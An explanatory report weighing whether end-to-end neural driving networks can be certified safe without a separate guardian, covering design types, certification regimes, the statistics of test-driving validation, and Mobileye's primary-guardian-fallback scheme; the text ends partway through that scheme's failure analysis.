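# Can end-to-end driving be certified as safe without a separate guardian?

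## What end-to-end driving, a guardian and certification mean

In end-to-end driving, one trained neural network turns a self-driving car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. The older approach, a modular pipeline, uses separate programs to detect vehicles, lanes and pedestrians, predict how road users will move, choose a path and steer. Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, and other companies have done the same. Mobileye, Waymo and many safety engineers argue that nobody can show that such a network is safe enough for driverless use without a guardian, a separate system that checks the network's plans and can overrule them. Tesla, Wayve and others are trying to show that their networks are safe enough, using driving data, simulators and their own safety arguments.

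### One stopped lorry, four designs

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and a lorry has stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead. The network takes in the last few seconds of camera images and outputs a path, which is a list of points for the car to follow over the next several seconds. The path crosses the centre line, passes the lorry and returns, putting the car in the oncoming lane for about five seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming car at the same speed would each cover roughly 70 metres, so they must be at least 140 metres apart, plus a margin, when the car pulls out.

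A guardian runs this sort of check. It makes its own estimate of where the lorry and the oncoming traffic are, compares the proposed path with that estimate, and either passes the path to the steering or blocks it. If the oncoming car is only 110 metres away, the guardian blocks the path and the self-driving car most likely brakes to a stop behind the lorry, which takes about 32 metres at a moderate 3 m/s².

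A guardian can make two kinds of error. It may block a safe path, leaving the car stuck behind the lorry while traffic builds up. It may also accept an unsafe path because it, like the network, has missed the oncoming car. This is most likely when both use the same camera and low sun has blinded it.

A pure end-to-end network drives without such a check, so the car follows whatever path the network outputs. The network represents the lorry only as a pattern of numbers, and no engineer can point to the part of it that means "lorry, stationary, 60 metres".

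Some end-to-end networks output a readable list of objects and lanes alongside the path, such as a lorry, a lane edge and an oncoming car at 110 metres. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this kind. Training signals run back through the whole network, as in a pure end-to-end design, but the network also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can use. The list helps engineers find out what went wrong, and they can penalise the network in training when a path runs into something on the list. However, the list alone does not prevent an unsafe path. The planning layers can draw on the network's internal numbers as well as the list, so the path may swing out in front of an oncoming car even when that car is on the list.

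A separate guardian can reject a path that the driving network proposes. In Mobileye's primary, guardian, fallback (PGF) scheme, the car then follows the path of a second complete driving system. Waymo runs an onboard "validation layer" that checks every path its model proposes.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a compound AI system as a driver made up of several specialised models, each tuned to one part of the task, and contrasts it with a single model that learns everything from images to controls. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) each give the car a chance to detect the lorry. Engineers write some of the rules by hand, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's published formulas for safe distances, so the car calculates the safe gap to the oncoming vehicle instead of relying on having learned it. A compound system can also contain a guardian, as Mobileye's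 does.

Companies and researchers do not use these names consistently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, says that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. In its narrowest sense, it means mapping camera images directly to steering, as the early experiments did. Many recent systems called end-to-end still use detected objects, maps and even safety filters internally. The survey counts them as end-to-end because developers train the parts together toward the final driving plan. UniAD, a research system that the survey treats as a turning point, has identifiable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around planning.

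"Compound AI" is just as ambiguous. General Motors also uses the term, but Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, applies it to a system with one shared network trained end to end, readable object and map outputs, and guardrails that act on the path. By the distinctions in the lorry example, this system is an object-and-lane network plus a guardian, and so is Waymo's. Mobileye nonetheless counts Waymo's system as compound.

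Whether something outside the network can stop a bad path is a better guide to a system than its label. Nothing outside the network can do this in the pure design, or in the one that only adds objects and lanes to the network's outputs. The disputed claim is about these two designs.

### What a certificate can be

"Certified" can refer to three different acts.

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles, a testing body runs set tests on the vehicles, and the authority grants or refuses approval. For example, the testing body might place a stationary target in the car's lane and send another vehicle toward it.

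In the United States, by contrast, the maker declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and then sells it. The regulator can test cars afterwards and force a recall, but it does not approve them beforehand. The standards developed around brakes, lights and crash protection, so a maker can sign the declaration in good faith without having shown anything about how its network picks a path round a lorry.

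A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the maker designed the system for. An outside assessor checks the argument for flaws. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, would have to give reasons to believe that the car won't pull out in front of oncoming traffic anywhere in that domain, including on roads where nobody has tested it.

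The design of the system matters most in the safety case. With a pure network, the maker's evidence is nearly all of one kind, namely how the whole car behaved on the road or in simulation. With a guardian, the maker can split the argument. It can claim that the network seldom proposes a bad path and that the guardian catches most of the bad ones, and then support each claim separately. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, makes a similar point about modular systems, whose parts engineers can test one at a time. A pure end-to-end network has no clear internal boundaries at which to do that. (The split argument has its own weak spot, which is the low-sun case, where network and guardian fail together.)

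So "can it be certified?" may have different answers for the same car. Tesla already sells its driving network in the United States on its own declaration, but nobody on either side takes that as proof that the network could drive safely with no one at the wheel.

### With and without a supervisor

In driver assistance, or Level 2, a person supervises the system and stays responsible for the car. The most capable versions are nicknamed "L2++". As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver enters a destination and the car handles steering, braking, lane choice and junctions for the whole trip, while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at once. In driverless operation, or Level 4, the system drives within its operational design domain without a person ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis work this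 way. Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff who could step in.

A supervising driver is, in effect, a guardian. In the lorry example, she sees the oncoming car and brakes. Even a "pure" network, with no guardian in its design, therefore has an outside check whenever a person supervises it. The car's safety then depends on how often the network makes an error and the driver also fails to react. Without the driver, nothing outside the network can correct its serious errors.

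Reliability is usually measured by mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours between safety-relevant failures. Here, a failure is any moment when a driver would have had to step in to prevent a crash. If the MTBF were 1,000 hours, a commuter who drives an hour a day would experience one failure in nearly three years and would probably think the system superb. A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, would have ten failures every day.

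Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), the two leading figures at Mobileye, thought in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that an end-to-end network could look very promising on the way to an MTBF of a few hours and still be orders of magnitude short of what driverless use needs. They estimated the MTBF of Tesla's system at roughly one hour from a single live demonstration by Elon Musk. One drive is very weak evidence for a failure rate, and this one took place before Tesla released its end-to-end network in 2024, but the gap between good assistance and driverless safety doesn't depend on that estimate.

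Whether a company can turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one is in dispute. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the attempt a "false summit" because a supervised system never bears sole responsibility, so human drivers smooth over some of the situations that matter. That seems right as far as it goes. When a driver prevents a crash by braking early at the lorry, nobody can learn with certainty whether the network would have braked a second later. The post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* points out that Tesla is taking this route. Nebot and Berrio Perez are much more optimistic about Tesla, but the pathway they call credible leads to a consumer product that keeps its human supervisor, so their optimism mostly doesn't address whether the system could become driverless.

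### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that nobody can certify end-to-end driving without a guardian comes in three strengths, and different evidence bears on each.

The strongest form of the objection to certifying a purely end-to-end system is that certification is impossible in principle, whatever the test results. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua came close to this in 2023. They wrote that there is "no way to guarantee" the absence of lapses of judgement in a fully neural system, and that it is hard to see how regulators could dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end system in every situation. Both points have force if a certificate has to be a guarantee, but that standard would also be a problem for compound systems. Their detectors are neural networks too, and a hand-written rule about safe distances gives no protection from an oncoming car that every detector has missed. Mobileye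 can guarantee only that the rule yields a safe response when the system has a correct picture of the scene. The conclusion that a pure network can never be certified therefore depends on a further assumption, that certification requires this narrower kind of guarantee for at least some parts of the system.

Mobileye has since supplied something like that extra premise. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements for a driverless system. Its mean time between failures must be at least as good as the human record, and it must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. A pure end-to-end network could meet the first requirement, at least on paper, because that requirement only concerns a failure rate. The second is much harder for it to meet,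 because the provider has to define unreasonable risk and then show that the car avoids it. Someone who thinks a good enough crash rate should suffice will reject the second requirement, and with it most of the case that certification without a guardian is impossible in principle.

A more modest version holds that certification is possible but impractical at the reliability that driverless cars need. The same 2023 essay concedes that an end-to-end network might reach a high enough mean time between failures with massive amounts of data and computing power, but argues that the evidence was unpromising and that each tenfold improvement is harder than the one before. This is a claim about cost and rates of progress, and new results can overturn it. It also fails to distinguish being safe enough from demonstrating it, since a network might become safe enough while the driving needed to demonstrate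 that remains too expensive for anyone to do.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told the news site Axios that a pure end-to-end design had been unable to meet the company's safety bar at the scale of its current service. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* presents this as a conclusion from Waymo's own trials of the approach. It deserves some weight, since few companies have tried both pure end-to-end and other designs at that scale. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives failure rates for the pure networks, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell.

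The third version is that current rules do not allow it. Whether this is true depends on the country, and a legislature can change the rules. Agarwal makes the milder claim that safety assurance for pure end-to-end systems is "challenging under current validation frameworks", because the traditional methods for verifying reliability are harder to apply. If an authority approved a pure network for driverless use, the legal claim would be false for that country. The approval would not show that the network was safe enough, since authorities can approve unsafe systems.

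### Who holds what, and what they sell

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, holds that an end-to-end network is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-driving and that learned parts belong inside an engineered structure with independent checks. The main proponents of this view are Amnon Shashua, its founder and chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer. Mobileye's technology is in more than 250 million vehicles, and the company explicitly uses this design as a selling point for its more automated products. It also plans to run its own robotaxis, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

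Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, calls an independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale. The company has a large head start in driverless miles, which Axios observes would be an advantage under the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt.

Agarwal, speaking for General Motors, says that pure end-to-end systems are hard to validate and that adding guardrails makes them safer but does not solve the problem. The second claim counts against the view that a guardian is enough, though Agarwal offers no measurements to support it. GM plans to base its whole range, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars, on a single system of the kind he recommends, so it has good reason to want regulators and customers to find that design convincing.

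Many academic safety engineers favour the doer/checker architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody fully trusts with a simpler checker that engineers develop to a higher standard. These academics don't sell cars, although some advise companies that do. Academics disagree, however. Nebot and Berrio Perez, roboticists at the University of Sydney, regard the move to end-to-end learning as a decisive shift and expect its safety to improve as companies train on rarer situations.

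Tesla holds that cameras and one network, trained on enough driving from its customers' cars, can match or beat systems with more sensors. Cost is a large part of why Tesla favors this approach. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite estimates that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla. A rule requiring a guardian with its own radar or lidar would reduce that advantage and could exclude the camera-only cars Tesla has already sold.

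Axios groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla as developers of end-to-end networks that they say can reason about the road in a humanlike way. Wayve, a London company, licenses its driving software to carmakers and competes directly with Mobileye. Carmakers are hedging between the two. They are developing high-end city driving with Wayve and others while extending their mass-market programmes with Mobileye into the 2030s, according to *Mobileye自动驾驶遇新挑战 AI芯片厂商抢占市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Waabi, based in Toronto, is developing driverless trucks. Both companies gain if regulators judge a system by how it drives and leave its internal design to the maker. Axios groups the companies by their use of a single network, but a company can use one and still run a separate safety check on its output.

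## How much test driving would prove a single network safe

A regulator who judges a network only by its driving has to count its failures over many hours on the road, because serious failures are rare even among human drivers. Safety engineers have argued since the 1990s that this takes too long to be practical for the most demanding safety targets. Their argument is mostly arithmetic, and it is much weaker for a company with a million cars than for one with a thousand, because the larger fleet accumulates hours faster.

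### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a company wants to show that its car fails less than once in 10 million hours, and it drives the car for T hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). A car that fails more often than the company claims could still pass this test by luck, but that becomes less likely as T increases.

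By convention, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ if a car with failure rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. The company therefore needs T = 3/λ hours without a failure, which is 30 million hours for a target of one failure per 10 million hours. Driving only 10 million hours would not be enough, because a car failing at exactly the target rate would have a 37% chance of completing them without a failure.

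If the car fails once during testing, the company needs 47 million hours, rather than 30 million, to claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At a rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing at most one failure in T hours is e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT reaches 4.74. If the company stops at 30 million hours, it can claim only that the car fails less than once in 6.3 million hours.

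Cars that meet the target can also fail the test. A car that fails a tenth as often as the target allows has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 million hours. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing must either build a car far safer than the target requires or plan for far more than 30 million hours of driving.

### Aircraft software, then cars

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem first. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

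The two NASA researchers thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies to be tested. Cars differ most from aircraft computers in how many copies can be tested. The researchers were also writing about extreme targets, and used the word "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Mobileye set its target at that same threshold in 2024.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They showed that an assessor who starts out ignorant, and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). The assessor should therefore give even odds that the system will run without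 failure for as long again, so they would have to watch it for a billion hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

The standard reference for cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

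That figure assumes the cars cause no deaths during the test. If they killed 20% fewer people than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years to drive.

A company needs far fewer miles to show that its cars reduce injuries or crashes than to show that they reduce deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles exceed both figures but fall short of the 275 million needed for deaths, which assumes that none occur.

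### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The 3/λ rule leaves out the evidence the maker has gathered before the car goes on the road, from testing the parts, running simulations and reviewing the design. Bayesian methods can include this evidence, but they normally require the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and few assessors could defend such a detailed belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less test driving. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below our engineering goal". The method then searches all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one least favourable to the car. If the car has had no failures in testing, that belief puts all the remaining doubt on failure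 rates just above the required bound, because those are the hardest to detect through testing.

Suppose the engineering goal is so strict that a car meeting it would almost never fail during the test. If the assessor starts with confidence θ that the car meets the goal, her confidence after n hours without a failure is roughly θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)), where λ is the failure rate she wants to rule out. If she starts from 90%, she reaches 95% when λn is about 0.75, a quarter of the usual 3. If she starts from 10%, she needs a λn of about 5.

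For the human death rate, and with a goal 100 times stricter, Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior confidence reduces the required test driving from 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak prior confidence raises it to 476 million. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, the same strong confidence would require about 7.5 million hours and the weak confidence about 52 million, compared with 30 million under the simple rule.

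However, this saving depends on having no deaths during testing. For a stricter bound of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the paper's formula with the strong prior requires roughly 190 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does. After a death, the least favourable belief is that a good car is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

The bigger problem for pure end-to-end driving is reaching 90% confidence before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues mention simulation and formal checks on neural networks, but their main example is a safety subsystem that is simple enough to verify by conventional means and may contain no learned parts. Such a subsystem is a guardian, or something close to one, so a company with a pure network has to get its prior confidence from simulation and tests of the network itself. If an assessor finds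 those unconvincing, the test driving required is closer to the 52 million hours than to the 7.5 million.

### Mobileye's three estimates

Mobileye has used this kind of arithmetic three times, with quite different results. In 2017 and 2020 it argued that collecting enough driving data to validate a self-driving car is impractical. In 2024 it argued instead that relying on more data alone to make a network reliable is too risky.

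Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took the human rate as one death per million hours of driving and set a target 1,000 times lower, or one death per billion hours. They concluded that validation would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If anything, this is too low, since a billion hours is only the average time between deaths at the target rate, and 95% confidence takes three billion. They chose the factor of 1,000 based on airbags and aviation standards, not on any regulatory requirement for cars.

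Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* (2020) counted crashes instead of deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and, according to the post, have about 6 million "accidents with injuries". At an assumed 10 mph, that is about one accident every 50,000 hours of driving. A target 1,000 times better is one every 50 million hours.

The post's figure of 6 million seems to be mislabelled and to count all reported crashes, not just injuries. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 5.7 million for the year, but only 2.3 million reported injuries. The human baseline for injuries would be about 130,000 hours at 10 mph, but that is very slow for a national average. At the 25 mph that the RAND report assumes, the baseline is about 52,000 hours, so the two problems cancel and the post's 50,000 is reasonable.

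The post *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) uses a target of 10 million hours between critical interventions to estimate how long a company would need to find and fix a network's rare faults. Mobileye uses the same figure in its work with carmakers on cars whose drivers can take their eyes off the road. The target also determines how much driving would prove that the network had met it.

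The table applies the 3/λ rule to each target. The smaller fleet has 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day. The larger is a hypothetical fleet used by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, with a million cars each driving an hour a day.

| Source | Failure counted | Target (hours per failure) | Clean hours needed | 1,000 robotaxis | A million cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017 | Death | 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years | 8 years |
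| Mobileye, 2020 | Crash | 50 million | 150 million | 41 years | 5 months |
| Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024 | Critical intervention | 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 30 days |

The 2017 and 2024 targets are based on different kinds of failure, so the hundredfold drop between them doesn't mean that validation became easier. A car that needed a critical intervention once in 10 million hours might kill someone more or less often than the 2017 target allows, depending on how many of those failures would have been fatal.

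### What a large fleet changes

For the 2024 target, the cost argument holds for a robotaxi company with 1,000 cars, which would need eight years to drive the required distance. No company would freeze its software for that long. The argument largely fails for a carmaker with a million cars, because its fleet would need only thirty days, less than many test programmes take, and its customers pay for the fuel.

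A company with enough cars for rare failures to be a regular problem also has enough cars to measure how often they happen. At the target rate, a million cars driving an hour a day would have one failure every ten days, and the fleet would need three times that long to demonstrate the rate. The same multiple applies to a fleet of any size. Mobileye justified its 2020 target by imagining 100,000 robotaxis driving five hours a day, which at that rate would have an accident about once a quarter. That fleet could demonstrate the target in three quarters.

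This method measures failures only after release. If a driverless fleet of a million cars used a network that failed once per million hours, ten times worse than the target, it would have about one failure a day. The company would discover the problem within a week, but only through accidents. To get the evidence before removing the drivers, the company would have to collect the 30 million hours in cars with people supervising them.

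A large fleet also doesn't make a network safe. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz took a figure of about 300 miles between critical interventions for Tesla's early 2024 software from a public tracking site and converted it to an MTBF of roughly 10 hours. Far fewer than 30 million hours of driving would show that such a network misses the target, so that much testing is needed only when a network is close to meeting it.

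### Hours with a driver at the wheel

Supervised hours are cheap to collect but hard to interpret, because a driver who brakes early hides what the network would have done. If the company counts only crashes, it measures the network and the driver together. Suppose drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. Thirty million crash-free hours would show that the network and driver together crash less than once in 10 million hours, but the network alone could still make a dangerous error every 100,000 hours.

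Alternatively, the company can count every necessary intervention as a failure, as the 2024 target requires, but it then has to decide which interventions were necessary. If drivers take over once every 100 hours for any reason, including impatience, they will take over 300,000 times in 30 million hours. The company has zero failures only if none of those takeovers prevented a crash. If one did and the company counts it, the required driving rises from 30 million hours to 47 million, which gives the company a strong incentive to dismiss doubtful cases.

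*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for an automatic monitor that overrules a driving system. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was needed. Analysts can use the recorded positions and speeds to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the result depends on their model of how everyone else would have reacted.

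They also found that coarse logs can make an assessor dangerously optimistic even when she tries to use them cautiously. Such logs record that the monitor made an error, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. A fleet log that records only "driver took over" seems at least as coarse. So the million-car fleet can collect enough hours, but each hour is weaker evidence of safety than an hour of driverless operation, and nobody can say precisely how much weaker.

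### When the software changes

The 30 million hours apply to only one version of the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that changing a single line of planning code means starting the count again, since nobody can rule out that the change has introduced a new failure. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that, for software in general, a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining is a harder case than editing one line, because it can alter the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to correct.

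The objection applies to Mobileye's planning software too, which is one reason the company wanted safety rules that it could prove mathematically. Its detectors are easier to test, because a detector's output has little effect on what the cameras see, so engineers can run each new version over the same recorded sensor data. A pure network outputs the car's path, and a different path would have changed what happened next, so replaying old recordings is not enough without a simulator.

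A million cars could repeat the 30 million hours for every release if the company released at most one version a month. With only a thousand robotaxis, a version would be replaced before the fleet had driven that many hours. Robotaxi operators, and any company that updates more than once a month, therefore need a way to use evidence from earlier versions to support new ones.

The oldest method extrapolates a trend. Reliability growth models use the times between failures, recorded as engineers find and fix faults, to project how reliable the latest version is. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the system. Zhao and colleagues (2020) recommend such extrapolation for planning a test programme but not for safety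 claims.

Testing improves a system more slowly as it goes on, because frequent faults show up first and each later fix removes a rarer one. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend from a small experimental program to aircraft-level reliability, and found that exposing the last fault that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years.

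Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful method. The assessor states how sure she is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again assumes the least favourable case that fits. Zhao and colleagues started with an old version that had driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, 19 million if she is 99% sure, and 170 million if she is 80% sure. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the 90% prior confidence applied only to the old version.

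For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, these figures correspond to about 2 million hours at 99% and 19 million at 80%. The 1,000 robotaxis would need seven months to drive the former and five years to drive the latter. The testing time therefore depends heavily on whether a company can justify being 99% sure.

A record of successful releases could justify confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much: if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no knowledge of the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in a row support 80% confidence, and it takes 98 in a row to support 99%. A release counts as a success only if it was no worse at preventing very rare failures, which the company could establish only by driving tens of millions of hours with each release. A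 company could have other reasons for confidence, such as a large suite of simulated tests that every release must pass, but then the argument depends on the simulator rather than on the road record.

Weak prior evidence makes the problem worse. If the assessor was only 10% sure that the old network met its engineering goal, this method supports no claim about the new one, even if the assessor is 80% sure that it is no worse and however far it drives. The company would have to assess the new version from scratch. This is probably the most serious statistical difficulty for a pure network, because it is retrained often and has no simple, verified part that could stay the same from one version to the next.

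### When the conditions change

Even an unchanged network doesn't have one fixed failure rate. It may fail more often in rain, in the dark or in heavy traffic, so its average depends on where and when people use it. A large fleet can finish the test too quickly to cover every season. A million cars can drive their 30 million hours in June, when most of their territory has no snow. Drivers may also switch the system off when conditions look difficult, so the count leaves out the hardest hours.

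*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a clean record in one season is worth in another. In its example, a car has driven through the winter and is about to drive through the summer in the same city, with the same software. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because 9% of summer driving situations are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. 1,000 clean winter situations can then replace only about 120 clean summer ones. Further winter driving helps less and less, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

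That is the favourable direction. A company moving from a dry city to a snowy one could not honestly claim that the new conditions are no worse, so the method would help it little or not at all. The paper also leaves for future work the case where software and conditions change at once, which is routine for robotaxi companies.

Releasing cars in stages avoids having to prove everything in advance. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with limited operation, uses its failure-free record to predict safety over a limited period ahead, and expands only as the prediction improves. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of driving another 100,000 hours without a failure after a million failure-free hours is 91%, but the chance of driving another million is only 50%. A company that wanted at least 91% at each stage could therefore add only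 a tenth of its accumulated hours at a time. Whenever it retrained the network, it would also have to justify counting the hours driven by earlier versions.

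## How a separate guardian lowers the failure rate, and what that assumes

Testing a pure network takes 30 million failure-free hours, but a company that adds a guardian can run several much shorter tests instead. If the car fails only when the network and the guardian go wrong at once, each can be allowed to fail much more often than a pure network could, and a large fleet can measure that higher failure rate in days. This works only if the two systems rarely go wrong for the same reason.

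### A simple checker for a complex driver

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known advocates of doer/checker designs for self-driving cars. The case for them starts with the fact that checking a path is easier than finding one. To get past the stopped lorry, the doer has to compare a huge number of paths and predict what everyone else will do. The checker gets one finished path and only has to work out whether it comes too close to anything. That is mostly geometry, and engineers can review such code line by line and sometimes prove it correct, which nobody can do for a network with many millions of parameters.

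If the checker works, a bad path from the doer delays the passengers but doesn't endanger them. The company can then concentrate its most rigorous development work on the checker (safety standards grade such work by "integrity level") and retrain the doer as often as it likes.

A simple checker has to be cautious, however. If it can't distinguish a pedestrian waiting at the kerb from one about to step out, it has to block any path that passes close to either. Engineers can give it more information so that it blocks fewer paths, but this makes it more complex and harder to verify. If they instead let the doer override the checker whenever the doer reports high confidence, a faulty doer could override the check meant to catch its errors.

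The bigger difficulty is that the checker has to detect what is on the road. A checker that limits a motor's speed can rely on one sensor, but the checker in the lorry example has to locate the lorry and the oncoming car, and engineers normally use neural networks for that.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified version of the design, camera, radar and lidar each feed a separate channel that tracks objects and checks the car's distance from them. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels call for one. Because the distance checks and the vote are so simple, the BMW team assumes they work exactly as specified. Most of the remaining uncertainty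 is in the trackers, which are neural networks.

So the simplicity argument covers only the last step of the check, not the perception before it. *Certified Control*, a paper from MIT, argues that the classic runtime monitor is not enough for self-driving cars. Another response, proposed in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), is to avoid neural networks in the backup's perception.

### Four kinds of error

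Mobileye doesn't rely on a guardian for everything. At the CES trade show in January 2025, its CEO, Amnon Shashua, divided a self-driving system's errors into four classes and gave a remedy for each, as Driving Vision News reported in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

| Class of error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | The car misjudges what another driver intends to do | The RSS rules |
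| Identifiable error | A sensor breaks, or a bug corrupts the computer's memory | Functional safety: the car detects the fault and takes corrective action |
| Reproducible error | The system doesn't recognise a baby lying on the road, and doesn't register that it has failed | Engineers recreate the situation on a test track and eliminate the risk, if it is an unreasonable one |
| Black swan | A rare "AI bug" that nobody predicted and nobody can easily reproduce | The PGF scheme, so that a failure takes at least two subsystems |

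Mobileye would accept some reproducible errors as reasonable risks. Shashua's example was two tyres going flat at the same time.

Whether an error counts as reproducible or as a black swan depends on what engineers have found so far. Once they can recreate a black swan, they can treat it like any other reproducible error. The guardian is therefore mainly for errors that nobody has found yet, so it is hard to say in advance whether the guardian will make the same ones. The maker of a pure network can also use test tracks and fault detection, but it has to find the undiscovered errors by driving or in simulation and then train the network to avoid them.

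### Why three systems cannot always vote

Suppose camera, radar and lidar each have their own system for deciding whether to brake. If any one system could trigger braking, the car would make roughly three times as many unnecessary stops. The car could instead brake only when at least two of the systems signal it to, as BMW's does.

Majority voting works for yes-or-no decisions. It fails when the three systems have to estimate where the lane is, because their estimates will usually all differ slightly. Averaging them can be worse than picking one. Where a lane forks, the average of a path to the left and a path to the right leads into the barrier between them. Errors in locating the lane also affect the RSS rules, which depend on knowing which vehicles are in the car's own lane.

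Mobileye designed PGF to extend the majority vote to decisions like these. As Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, the primary and the fallback each estimate the lane, while the guardian only judges whether the primary's estimate is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's estimate, which the guardian does not check. The same rule works for whole paths.

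For a yes-or-no decision, PGF gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example of a braking decision, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them, forming a majority of two.

### Why a crash takes two failures

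Suppose that, in any given hour, each of the three parts fails with a probability of at most ε, and that their failures are independent. The primary or the fallback fails if it outputs an unsafe path. The guardian fails if it accepts an unsafe path or rejects a safe one. The car can then end up on an unsafe path in only three ways:

- The primary's path is unsafe, and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary's path is unsafe and the guardian rejects it, but the fallback's path is unsafe too.
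- The primary's path is safe, but the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's path is unsafe.

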